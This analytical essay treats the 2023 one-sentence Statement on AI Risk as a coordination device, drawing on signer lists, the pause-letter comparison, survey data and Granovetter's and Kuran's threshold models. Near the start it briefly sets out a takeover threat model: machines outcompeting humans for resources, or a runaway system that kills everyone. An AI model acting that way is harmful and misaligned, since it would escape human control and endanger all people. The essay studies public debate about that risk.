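# The One-Sentence Statement on AI Extinction Risk as a Coordination Device

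## The statement and the silence it was meant to break

The *Statement on AI Risk* is a one-sentence open letter about the danger that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023 with the names of several hundred scientists, executives and public figures. The sentence is 22 words long. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ends by placing that risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signers did not say how AI would cause extinction, how likely they thought this was or when it might happen, and they did not ask for a law, a treaty or a halt to research.

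People who fear extinction from AI expect developers to build systems that outperform humans at nearly everything, and they doubt that anyone knows how to control such systems. In *Facing AI extinction*, a magazine comment from April 2023, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger made the basic argument by analogy. Humans used their cognitive abilities to outcompete other species for resources, and many of those species died out; more capable machines could do the same to humans. He added that human owners would not necessarily stay in charge, because many might accept a 1 per cent risk of a runaway system that kills everyone for a 99 per cent chance at enormous wealth and power.

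The Center put a short preamble above the sentence. It says that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public already discuss a wide range of AI risks, but that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The statement was meant to overcome that difficulty and open up discussion, and also to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take the worst risks seriously. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Most open letters make a demand of somebody in power, but the Center was at least as interested in other people who might already agree, and in what those people believed about each other.

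### Who started it and who wrote it

The idea came from Krueger, who appeared before a Canadian parliamentary committee as a professor at the University of Montreal and said, "I initiated a statement". In 2023, while at the University of Cambridge, he proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. The Center for AI Safety then took on the project, and in its newsletter a week after the launch, it said that it had written the statement.

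The Center named no individual drafter, though its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, explained the statement to the press. Krueger does not describe the drafting in his testimony or in the opening part of his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, which mentions the statement only in passing. Drafts and emails would show whether the organisers chose a single sentence with the social problem in mind or found that rationale after choosing it. The rationale dates at least from the statement's release, since the Center published the preamble explaining it together with the sentence.

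### Who signed and who did not

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by launch day, Roose reported in the New York Times (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They share a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for early work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI systems.

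The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is mostly a list of credentials, and it shows which ones the organisers thought would count. They named Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; two people who co-wrote the standard textbook on deep learning; and the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio. They also named David Silver, one of the scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT up to that time. More than a hundred signers were professors of AI. Signers from outside the field included philosophers, climate scientists, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. The signers came from more than two dozen countries and included professors at Chinese universities. The Center's website sorts the names into "AI Scientists",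 which includes Hassabis and Amodei, and "Other Notable Figures", which includes Altman.

The statement was new in having company leaders among its signatories. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had asked for a six-month halt to training the largest models in what became known as the pause letter. More than 1,000 people had signed that letter, but few of them came from the leading AI labs.

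The most conspicuous absentee was Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta. Roose noted that he had not signed as of launch day. The Center for AI Safety wrote that "leaders from Meta have not signed", which leaves open whether other Meta employees did. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was also missing. The Center published no list of the people it had approached, so an absent name can mean a refusal, an unanswered email or no invitation. LeCun's absence is easier to interpret, because he had loudly and often dismissed such warnings in public and there is no reason to suspect him of hiding a worry.

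### The organisers' diagnosis

The organisers said that several hundred eminent people needed help to say one sentence because the AI field had made the subject risky to raise. Krueger told the Canadian committee that for most of his time in AI research, human extinction was "a taboo topic" and researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". In his interview with Roose, Hendrycks called the letter a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had so far expressed their concerns only in private. He also said that even people inside AI believed there were only a "handful of doomers" (slang for those who expect AI to end in disaster), when in fact many would privately admit to such concerns.

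Social scientists have names for the parts of this story. In an office, ten colleagues might stay late every Friday for drinks that their manager set up. Most would rather go home, but each tells the others how nice it is. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. Each colleague sees the other nine looking happy and concludes that they are all enjoying it. This is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not.

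Now somebody starts a note asking to end the drinks. Anyone who signs risks losing the manager's goodwill and a reputation for being good company, and being grouped with the one colleague who complains about everything. These risks are the *signing cost*. Ana signs anyway. Bo would never have signed first but does not mind signing second. Carla signs once there are two names, and by the end of the evening there are eight. A *cascade* is a chain in which each person who speaks leads others to speak.

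The same note could also fail. If eight of the ten really do enjoy the drinks, their smiles were honest, and the note gets only two signatures however tactfully Ana words it. Before the note goes round, a visitor could not tell this office from one where people hide their dislike. An observer of AI research in early 2023 had the same problem. Few researchers spoke publicly about extinction, and their silence was as consistent with hidden worry as with no worry. A statement designed to make speaking easier can have a large effect if researchers are hiding their worry, but little if they are not worried and first need to be persuaded.

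### What supports it

Krueger and Hendrycks both had a stake in the diagnosis because it justified their project, so it needs independent support, which is uneven.

The best-documented part of the silence is that speaking up was unpleasant. Krueger, who began a master's degree in Montreal in 2013, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI became superhuman. He answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. Almost everyone he talked to about the danger in those early years, he writes, mocked him openly or accused him of fear-mongering. That is one organiser's memory, but two other pieces of evidence involve people who did not organise the statement. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and, according to Roose, said he had done so to speak more freely about the harms AI might do. The White House press secretary,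 Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter that spring when the question came up at a press conference of whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI might kill literally everyone, as Krueger noted at the time.

None of this shows that anyone lost a job for raising extinction risk. Krueger raised it at every chance he got and went on to professorships at Cambridge and Montreal. He may have been lucky, and researchers who gave up or kept quiet leave no comparable record. In any case, people keep quiet because of the penalty they expect, which can be far worse than anything colleagues or employers would actually do.

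There is much less evidence of hidden worry, and some of the evidence against it comes from Krueger. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that when he arrived in Montreal he expected the experts to have good reasons not to be concerned, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about it. He found that most had not thought about it, though a few were looking forward to AI replacing humanity. In his magazine comment, published only weeks before the statement, he argued that researchers dismissed the risk for cultural and historical reasons. After several waves of hype had come to nothing, most had stopped asking what would follow if they succeeded, and in his experience they often did not know the arguments for concern, in which case they were not falsifying a preference.

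The two most famous signers, Bengio and Hinton, also appear to have changed their minds rather than hidden a long-held worry, and they made the change public by signing. After the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject into the newspapers, Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, blamed the alarm on people reading too much science fiction. He played it down on Radio Canada and argued with Krueger in an email thread that ran to 66 replies. Hinton said, in a remark the Center for AI Safety quoted in its newsletter, that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. The preamble's phrase about a "growing number" of experts fits a change of mind at least as well as it fits an admission of long-held beliefs.

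Hendrycks's term "coming-out" also does not quite fit at least one of the executives. Earlier that month Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and had supported licences for developers of the largest models. Still, "quite wrong" is much milder than extinction, and he may have kept the stronger word private until the statement.

The accounts can be reconciled if they describe different years. Krueger told the committee that he had watched more researchers become concerned over time. Perhaps researchers had hardly considered the question in 2013, but by 2023 many had, disliked the answer and saw no colleagues saying the same. That seems the most plausible version of the diagnosis, though it is a weaker claim than saying that researchers hid their dread for a decade.

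The remaining claim, that researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried, rests on Hendrycks's word. He had just helped collect several hundred signatures, so he had reason to know, but people who agree to sign are a poor sample of those who keep quiet. He also said "many", whereas pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense requires that most researchers were worried. The nearest parallel comes from politics. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, describes a dinner at which he urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest comment from the guests was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he or she was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years. Soares adds that members of Congress praised his forthcoming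 book on the subject in private but would not endorse it in public. This fits the pattern Hendrycks described, but it concerns politicians two years after the statement, and Soares is an advocate with a book to promote who is not free to share all the details. Anonymous surveys of researchers are a fairer test, because respondents don't put their reputations at risk.

Whatever silence there was in 2023 had mostly ended by the autumn of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that spread online that September after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post. It reports that millions of people had just learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or far higher. So researchers were by then giving the odds that the 2023 signers had left out, but much of the public had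 not noticed until that September that they were worried at all.

### Three choices

The organisers made three choices that could have made speaking out easier and led more people to do it. One was to cut the text to a single claim, which left signers with less to defend or disown. It is unclear whether this brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away or only made signing easier for people who would have signed any similar statement.

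The organizers showed the text to a few high-profile experts, including Hinton, before it reached employees at the big labs. Famous signatories may protect the people who sign after them, though perhaps less than it seems, because doctoral students know they have more to lose than a famous researcher near the end of a career.

Finally, the Center published hundreds of names on the same day, so no signer had to stand alone in public until others joined. The question is what the single release achieved that the same people speaking up one at a time over several months would not have.

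## How short wording lowers the cost of signing

The 2023 statement was easy to sign because its signers had to agree to very little, which is also mostly why it is short. A short text can still be hard to sign. "Ban all AI research tomorrow" has only five words, and hardly any AI researcher would sign it.

### What a signer agrees to

"Mitigating" a risk means making it smaller or less severe. Signers accept that people can do this but don't say how, so people with very different plans for mitigation could sign. Roose reported that, a week before the launch, Altman and two other OpenAI executives had called for cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research and an international safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Krueger, who proposed the sentence, has since told the Canadian committee that one simple way to stop the race would be to get rid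 of advanced AI chips and the factories that produce them.

The statement's factual claim, in the words "the risk of extinction from AI", is that such a risk exists and is large enough to be worth reducing. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can sign next to someone who puts it at 70. It also gives no date, so signers can expect the danger in five years or in fifty. The words "from AI" cover more than one mechanism, such as machines taking the resources humans need to live or people using AI to design a pathogen.

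"Should be a global priority" is a judgement about importance, and the sentence names nobody who has to act. Hendrycks named the AI industry and the world's governments in the press release, but the signers endorsed only the sentence. They also agreed only to "a" priority, which can be one of many. Krueger (2026) later wrote that mitigating the risk ought to be "an overriding priority", since every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That version is no longer than the original, but many of the signers would probably have declined to sign it.

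The vaguest word is "alongside". *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities' follow-up to its own opinion poll, lists three ways to read it: AI might be exactly as important as pandemics and nuclear war, in roughly the same class, or simply one item in a general portfolio of risks. The Center put one of the stronger readings in the headline of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone who had signed with the portfolio reading in mind could fairly have complained about that headline. At least one signer, the security expert Bruce Schneier, later said he had been thinking more of the comparisons than the word "extinction".

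"Such as" introduces examples, so signers did not deny that other dangers belong on the list.

On everything the signers left open, from the probability to the policy, people who share a worry about AI disagree, often bitterly.

### Disagreement, ridicule and employers

A researcher deciding whether to sign in May 2023 could expect several kinds of trouble, and a short text helps much more with some than with others.

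Short wording helps most when potential signers disagree over details. Anyone who signs a long letter may have to defend a forecast they doubt or a policy they think is foolish, possibly for years. A statement that leaves out forecasts and policies doesn't commit its signers to defending them.

Short wording does much less to protect signers from ridicule. The colleagues who thought Krueger crazy were reacting to the idea of extinction, which is just as strange in one sentence as in ten paragraphs. Brevity may even leave signers more exposed, because they can't tell a sneering colleague, as signers of a long letter can, that they mainly wanted more money for safety research. But a minimal text also gives mockers less material, since it contains no date that can pass uneventfully and no story about killer machines to pick apart. Respected names on the list probably protect signers from ridicule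 more than the wording does.

Whether signing a statement puts employees in conflict with their employer depends on what the statement calls for. An OpenAI engineer who signed the pause letter would have been publicly asking her own company to stop training its next model. The 2023 statement contained no request to her company, though by signing it she would still have been saying that the technology she worked on could kill everyone, which would be awkward in most workplaces. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, wrote that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while Google employed him, and no wording would have removed that kind of restraint. But the most direct conflict, between an employee's signature and the employer's plans, comes from the demand, so a one-line demand for a pause would have caused it too.

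### What each added clause costs

Meyer reported that Hendrycks kept the statement short because, with a longer one, "people might object to small details". Such objections can add up quickly. Hendrycks also told Roose that the organisers did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

Suppose that 95 per cent of the people on an organiser's list would accept any given clause, and that a person refuses to sign if they reject even one. If objecting to one clause makes a person no more or less likely to object to another, the share who will sign a text with *n* clauses is 0.95ⁿ. That is 95 per cent for one clause, about 60 per cent for ten, and about 21 per cent for Hendrycks's menu of thirty, even though most people would accept nearly everything on it.

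Independence is a strong assumption. A researcher who distrusts government will probably dislike both a new regulator and a new liability law, so adding the second clause loses fewer signatories than the formula implies. At the extreme, the same 5 per cent object to every clause, and adding more loses no one else. In a middle case, half the candidates accept 99 clauses in 100 and the other half accept 91, which still averages 95. Objections can also overlap less than they would by chance, if each clause annoys different people.

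| Who objects | 1 clause | 10 clauses | 30 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people, to every clause | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Mostly the picky half | 95% | 65% | 40% |
| Anyone, independently | 95% | 60% | 21% |
| Different people, to each clause | 95% | 50% | 0% |

Nobody measured the real acceptance rates, so the 95 per cent is only an illustration. The rule that one bad clause makes a person refuse is also too strict. People do sign texts they partly dislike, and some then hedge in public, as several signers of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter did. In the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers admitted that not all their signatories agreed with them "a hundred percent" and said that this was fine. Apart from the experts the organisers had consulted, signers first saw the letter when they were asked to sign it. The formula also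 leaves out people who would sign only if the text asked for something.

Hendrycks also wanted the statement to be short because a long list of interventions, he told Roose, "dilutes the message". This reason concerns readers more than signers, and the coverage supports it to some extent. A journalist reporting on a long letter has to choose which part to quote, but Meyer could print the entire statement in his second paragraph and point out that nothing was left out.

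### The pause letter as a comparison

The best available comparison is the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which went out two months earlier to many of the same people. The letter has seven paragraphs. It calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs do not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts should write shared safety protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also calls for researchers to focus on making existing systems safer and easier to understand. Finally, it lists seven things that developers and policymakers should set up, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic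 content and liability for harm caused by AI.

That makes about a dozen demands. If 95 per cent of candidates accepted each one, and their objections were independent, about 54 per cent would accept them all. The signers also had to accept many descriptive claims, such as that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build minds that nobody could understand or reliably control.

The pause letter, though longer, has collected 31,810 signatures, while the 2023 statement had several hundred at its launch. These totals are weak evidence of the effect of wording, because the Institute invited the general public to sign, while the Center selected its signatories and verified them by email or personal contact. Individuals who turned down the long text and accepted the short one are better evidence.

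Altman is the best-known case. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that the pause letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also complained that an earlier version said OpenAI was training GPT-5, which he denied. Hendrycks wanted to avoid exactly this kind of objection to a detail. According to Business Insider, Altman added that he really agreed with parts of the letter's thrust. As Meyer pointed out, the 22-word statement hardly contains more nuance than the pause letter did, but it drops the pause. A demand to stop work needs precise terms, and the statement could omit them because it made no such demand. Altman may also simply not have wanted to stop, and have cited nuance as a polite reason.

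Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it far too weak. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had signed, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He then signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Altman's objection was that the pause was badly specified. Rewriting the demand to please one of them would have made it worse for the other, as in the bottom row of the table, where objections come from different people. Leaving the demand out removed both objections. Bill Gates, who had said that asking one group to pause would not solve the challenges, also signed the shorter text.

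The shorter wording did not change everyone's decision. Mila, Bengio's institute, announced his signature on the pause letter in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), and he also signed the one-sentence statement, so brevity was not what persuaded him. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, signed neither. Fortune (2023) reported that he had called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter because AI was already helping people in education and health care and because only governments could enforce a pause. These objections did not apply to the one-sentence statement. But Ng did not regard extinction from AI as a priority, so he disagreed with the one claim that remained, and shortening the text could not win his signature.

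These cases fit the idea that a minimal text is easier to sign, but they can't isolate the effect of length. The texts came from different organisations and asked for different things. By late May, Hinton had left Google, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had been to the White House to discuss regulation, so the subject was more familiar than it had been in March. Someone had also shared the Institute's letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people had added false names to it, which probably made cautious researchers more hesitant. The statement's lack of a demand explains the best-known switches most directly, since Altman, Yudkowsky and Gates had each given the letter's demand as their reason for not signing it.

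A very short text can still be demanding. The Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The head of a company that is trying to build superintelligence could not comfortably sign it.

### Why the organisers kept the word "extinction"

If the only aim had been to make signing easy, the organisers would have done better to write that managing the risks of advanced AI should be a global priority. Almost nobody in the field would have objected to that, and no White House spokesperson would have laughed at it. The Center for AI Safety itself used a milder phrase, "advanced AI's most severe risks", in the preamble directly above the sentence.

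But people could already voice milder concerns without help. Altman broke no taboo when he warned senators that the technology could "go quite wrong". If several hundred scientists had signed a sentence about managing risks, a doctoral student who privately feared extinction would not have learned whether they shared that fear. So the organisers kept the claim about extinction, the one that was hard to voice, and removed nearly everything else that people might object to. This was a sensible response to the problem as they described it, though most of the ridicule remained.

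There is some evidence on how many people the word "extinction" put off, but it comes from surveys of the public. Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities put the Center for AI Safety's sentence to 2,503 American adults online on 2 and 3 June 2023, and 59 per cent agreed with it while 26 per cent disagreed. In a follow-up, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. This time 31.2 per cent disagreed with the sentence, and 23.4 per cent of those, or about 7 per cent of the whole sample, said that AI would not cause extinction. Some of them worried about AI in other ways. One thought the extinction risk "overblown" but feared what governments would do to their own people with the technology, and might have agreed with a milder sentence.

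Only 2.9 per cent of those who disagreed mentioned science fiction, or fewer than one in a hundred of all respondents. Ridicule was evidently not the public's main response, at least in writing to a survey firm. But researchers fear the opinion of colleagues, which the survey did not measure. Rethink Priorities also did not test a version without the word, so the figures show the reasons people gave but not how many more would have agreed to a softer statement.

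*From Catastrophic to Concrete (2025)* makes a broader case against the word "extinction". It argues that people react badly to being told about existential risk, and that there is little strong evidence that prominent warnings since the release of ChatGPT have increased public interest in regulating AI. This is a serious criticism of a campaign to mobilise voters, but a weaker one of a text meant to help experts speak, because an expert can benefit from knowing that respected colleagues are worried even if the public is indifferent.

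### Two comparisons, and a missing one

A minimal statement would have ended after twelve words, at "priority". The organisers added ten more to compare AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. This departed from their own principle of minimal wording, since a comparison gives potential signatories one more thing to object to.

Comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war gave signers some protection from ridicule. Governments already spend money on both risks, and serious people work on them, so a signer could present AI as a new item on a familiar list. Rethink Priorities suggests that the comparisons also show the scale of the problem and stop readers from mistaking the statement for a warning about job losses. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks also drew lessons from them. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, which was a reason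 to build institutions early, and that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

The comparisons also irritated people. The most common complaint in the follow-up survey, from 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. About 11 per cent of the whole sample made this complaint, a larger share than objected to the claim about extinction itself. "It's not nuclear war bad," one respondent wrote. Some of these people might have agreed to the first twelve words, which leave out the comparisons, although many would have named a more urgent problem whatever the sentence said.

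The Center gave no reason for leaving climate change out. Supporters who discussed the launch online guessed that mentioning it would have drawn attacks from both sides in American politics, from people who think the climate threat is exaggerated and from people who would think the statement presented AI as competing with it. Others thought leaving it out was a mistake because the signers seemed to be ignoring an obvious threat. Both groups were guessing, and several people in them acknowledged that they were.

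Climate campaigners signed the statement even though it left out climate change. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben why he had signed a text that might take attention from his own cause. McKibben replied that, having watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago, he was always hopeful that people might address one of these challenges in time. Hassabis, who also signed, told the Guardian that October that the world must treat the risks from AI as seriously as the climate crisis, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, published an open letter that named the climate crisis together with pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. So a text that included climate change could attract signers, but there is no way to tell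 whether it would have attracted the same ones.

### The objection about present harms

Critics objected most strongly that the statement drew attention away from present harms. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, had already said that the pause letter fed the hype around AI, even though its footnotes cite a paper she co-wrote. On the day of the 2023 statement, she tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract everyone from what they were doing, including data theft, wasteful energy use, the scaling of biases and the pollution of the information ecosystem (Goudarzi, 2023). Meyer partly agreed. He thought the statement directed attention to possible long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias, and he was more worried that AI would fray society slowly, as he believed social media had.

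One claim concerns the signers' motives and applies mainly to company executives, whose interests are a separate question. The other is that talk of extinction crowds out work on harms people already suffer, whatever the speaker intends.

The organisers replied that both kinds of risk need work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as further risks, and argued that many remedies address both kinds. Making developers legally liable for what their systems do, as the AI Now Institute had proposed in an open letter, would cover both copyright infringement and helping someone make a chemical weapon. A rule that lets humans override a system's decisions guards against biased decisions today and uncontrolled agents later. The Center said it had publicly supported several such proposals from AI ethics researchers.

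The crowding-out claim also has weak steps. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused more concern about extinction. It also questions why more investment would have to distract anyone from present harms. According to a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, Hoes and Gilardi found experimentally that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. That counts against the simplest form of the objection, in which each person has a fixed supply of worry. It does not settle whether funders, regulators and newspapers, which have limited budgets and front-page space, neglect one subject for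 the other.

The organisers' reply also had a practical weakness because the statement was so short. They made the reply in a preamble, a press release and a newsletter, none of which the signers had signed. The pause letter at least mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. A researcher who studied bias and feared that signing would look like dismissing her own field could not point to anything in the statement's 22 words to show otherwise. An extra sentence about present harms might have persuaded her to sign, but it would also have given everyone else on the list another clause to object to.

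## Threshold models and the effect of a small fall in cost

If a researcher refuses to sign because of one clause, the organisers may lose more than her signature. Some of her colleagues may have been waiting to see whether people like her signed, and others may have been waiting for those colleagues. If everyone decided alone, a clause that 5 per cent of people disliked would lose 5 per cent of the signatures. But when people's decisions depend on who else signs, making the sentence slightly easier to sign can add anywhere from no signatures to nearly all of them.

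### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how this can happen. He looked at decisions with two options, such as striking or staying at work, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others do the same. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person, who then acts too. Granovetter adapted the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation. His main example is a riot, but he thought the idea would apply to many other things, including the spread of birth control in Korean villages and when people feel able to walk out of a boring lecture.

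A hundred people are milling around in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and in the end all hundred riot.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by somebody whose threshold is 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but everybody else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from a hundred to one. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one "demented troublemaker" among them, although the two crowds are almost identical. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer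 what individuals want from what a group does. The same caution applies to a long list of signatures as well as to silence, since many of the signers might never have spoken up without the others.

Few real groups have exactly one person at every threshold. Granovetter therefore imagined random crowds of a hundred people from a large city where 1 per cent of the population has each threshold from 0 to 99. In 37 per cent of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. In another 14 per cent, one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. More than half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same city. Two organisers who each approached a hundred AI researchers with the same text could likewise get different results by chance.

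People also pay more attention to their friends than to strangers. Suppose a woman with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100, and 48 have joined the riot, just too few for her to join. But she knows 20 of the people there, and 15 of those have joined. If each friend counts double, she in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and she joins too. Friendships can also stop a riot from spreading. When Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth simulated crowds with one person at each threshold, most combinations of friendship and influence led most often to a single rioter. Friendships had much less effect on the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, and rarely brought it above five to ten rioters.

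### Where the process stops

The general rule needs only one function. Let F(x) be the share of a group whose thresholds are x or lower. If a share r(t) has acted by time t, then everyone with a threshold at or below r(t) will have acted by the next step:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when another step adds nobody. This happens at an equilibrium, where

F(r) = r

In words, the share of people acting equals the share whose thresholds are at or below it.

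A group can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose 10 per cent of researchers will sign whatever anyone else does, and all the others will sign once 30 per cent have. If no one has signed yet, signing stops at 10 per cent. But if 30 per cent had signed, the rest would follow, and that outcome would be just as stable. A group that starts with no signatures stops at the lowest equilibrium, even when most of its members would be happy at a higher one.

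Granovetter next gave his hundred people thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly a hundred at a standard deviation of about 12.2. It then falls gradually towards 50, because a very wide curve gives almost half the people thresholds below 0 and almost half thresholds above 100.

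When the thresholds have a standard deviation of 12, about 1.9 per cent of the group have thresholds of 0 or less and act on their own. They bring in a few others, and the process stops at about 4 per cent. With a standard deviation of 13, about 2.7 per cent act on their own, and the total rises to 4.3 per cent, then 5.6 and then 6.8. It reaches only about 16 per cent at the eighth step, but 94 per cent by the eleventh. A wider spread makes some people more timid and others bolder, but the additional bold people matter more because they start the process.

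Granovetter admitted that he had no sociological explanation for such a sudden jump. It happens because the curve stops crossing the line F(r) = r at the low end. Anyone who looked only at average attitudes would see no difference between the two groups.

### Honesty and reputation

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given and did not try to explain how the preferences behind them formed. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, derived thresholds from the conflict between what people believe and what it is safe to say. He wanted to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), a critique of such models, recounts that he later applied similar ideas to the 1989 uprisings in Eastern Europe.

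In the model, people publicly support either a government, whose position is 0, or an opposition, whose position is 1. A person with private preference x who publicly expresses y gets a total benefit of

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the benefit to her reputation, which grows with the size of the side she supports. N is the comfort of integrity, which is greatest when she says exactly what she thinks. Kuran left out any benefit from actually changing the government, because one person's support hardly affects the outcome. The same is true of most open letters. A professor who adds her name to several hundred others can hardly expect it to change a government's policy, so her personal gain or loss from signing matters more.

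An earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock left out integrity and held that people join a revolution as soon as it offers them more than the government does, even if they detest its programme. Kuran pointed out that some of the Shah's supporters in Iran held out at great risk even after he had fallen. If people value integrity, those who most dislike the old regime should speak out first, and its most sincere supporters should switch last.

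People in this model act on the share of support they expect the opposition to have. An equilibrium is an expected share that matches the actual share once people act on it. In one of Kuran's invented cases, zero support and unanimous support are both stable, with a dividing line at 20 per cent. If people expect 15 per cent support, the opposition shrinks to nothing, but if they expect 25 per cent, it grows until everyone has joined.

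Kuran then made opposition more attractive relative to loyalty, which is roughly what a lower signing cost does. In one case, silence stopped being an equilibrium and support for the opposition rose from zero to 100 per cent. In another, where fewer people privately disliked the government, a large improvement in the rewards for opposing it raised support from zero to only 5 per cent. Unanimous opposition was still possible, but only if expected support first exceeded 25 per cent. These figures come from curves Kuran drew to illustrate the theory, not from data on any country.

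Changing people's minds may not be enough to make them speak out. Kuran described a case in which 20 per cent of people have the strongest possible private preference for the opposition, but none of them speaks because each would be alone. Concern about AI could similarly have grown among researchers for years before outsiders noticed.

### From cost to threshold

A much simpler version of Kuran's model shows how the signing cost determines a threshold. A researcher gains b from saying honestly what she believes. If nobody else has spoken, speaking costs her c, and this cost shrinks in proportion as others speak. Once a share s of her colleagues has spoken, it is c(1 − s). She speaks if

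b ≥ c(1 − s)

which is the same as

s ≥ 1 − b/c

The right-hand side is her threshold. With b = 2, it is 0.8 when c = 10, so she waits until four-fifths of her colleagues have spoken. It is 0.5 when c = 4. When c = 2, the threshold is 0 and she is willing to go first.

The same reduction in cost has a much larger effect on someone who is already nearly willing to speak. Lowering c from 10 to 8 moves her threshold only from 0.8 to 0.75, whereas lowering it from 4 to 2 moves it from 0.5 to 0. Wording that lowers c should therefore have the most effect on the boldest people, whom a cascade needs first. It may do little to close a gap among the higher thresholds of people who are still frightened.

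A researcher's threshold depends on the ratio of b to c, and shortening a text can reduce both. A researcher who wants a pause gets less satisfaction from signing a sentence that does not ask for one. If removing the demand lowers her c from 4 to 3 and her b from 2 to 1.5, her threshold stays at 0.5. A softer word than "extinction" would likewise have lowered both b and c for someone who privately feared extinction. For someone who rejects the claim altogether, b is zero or negative, and wording that lowers c will not make her sign before her colleagues do.

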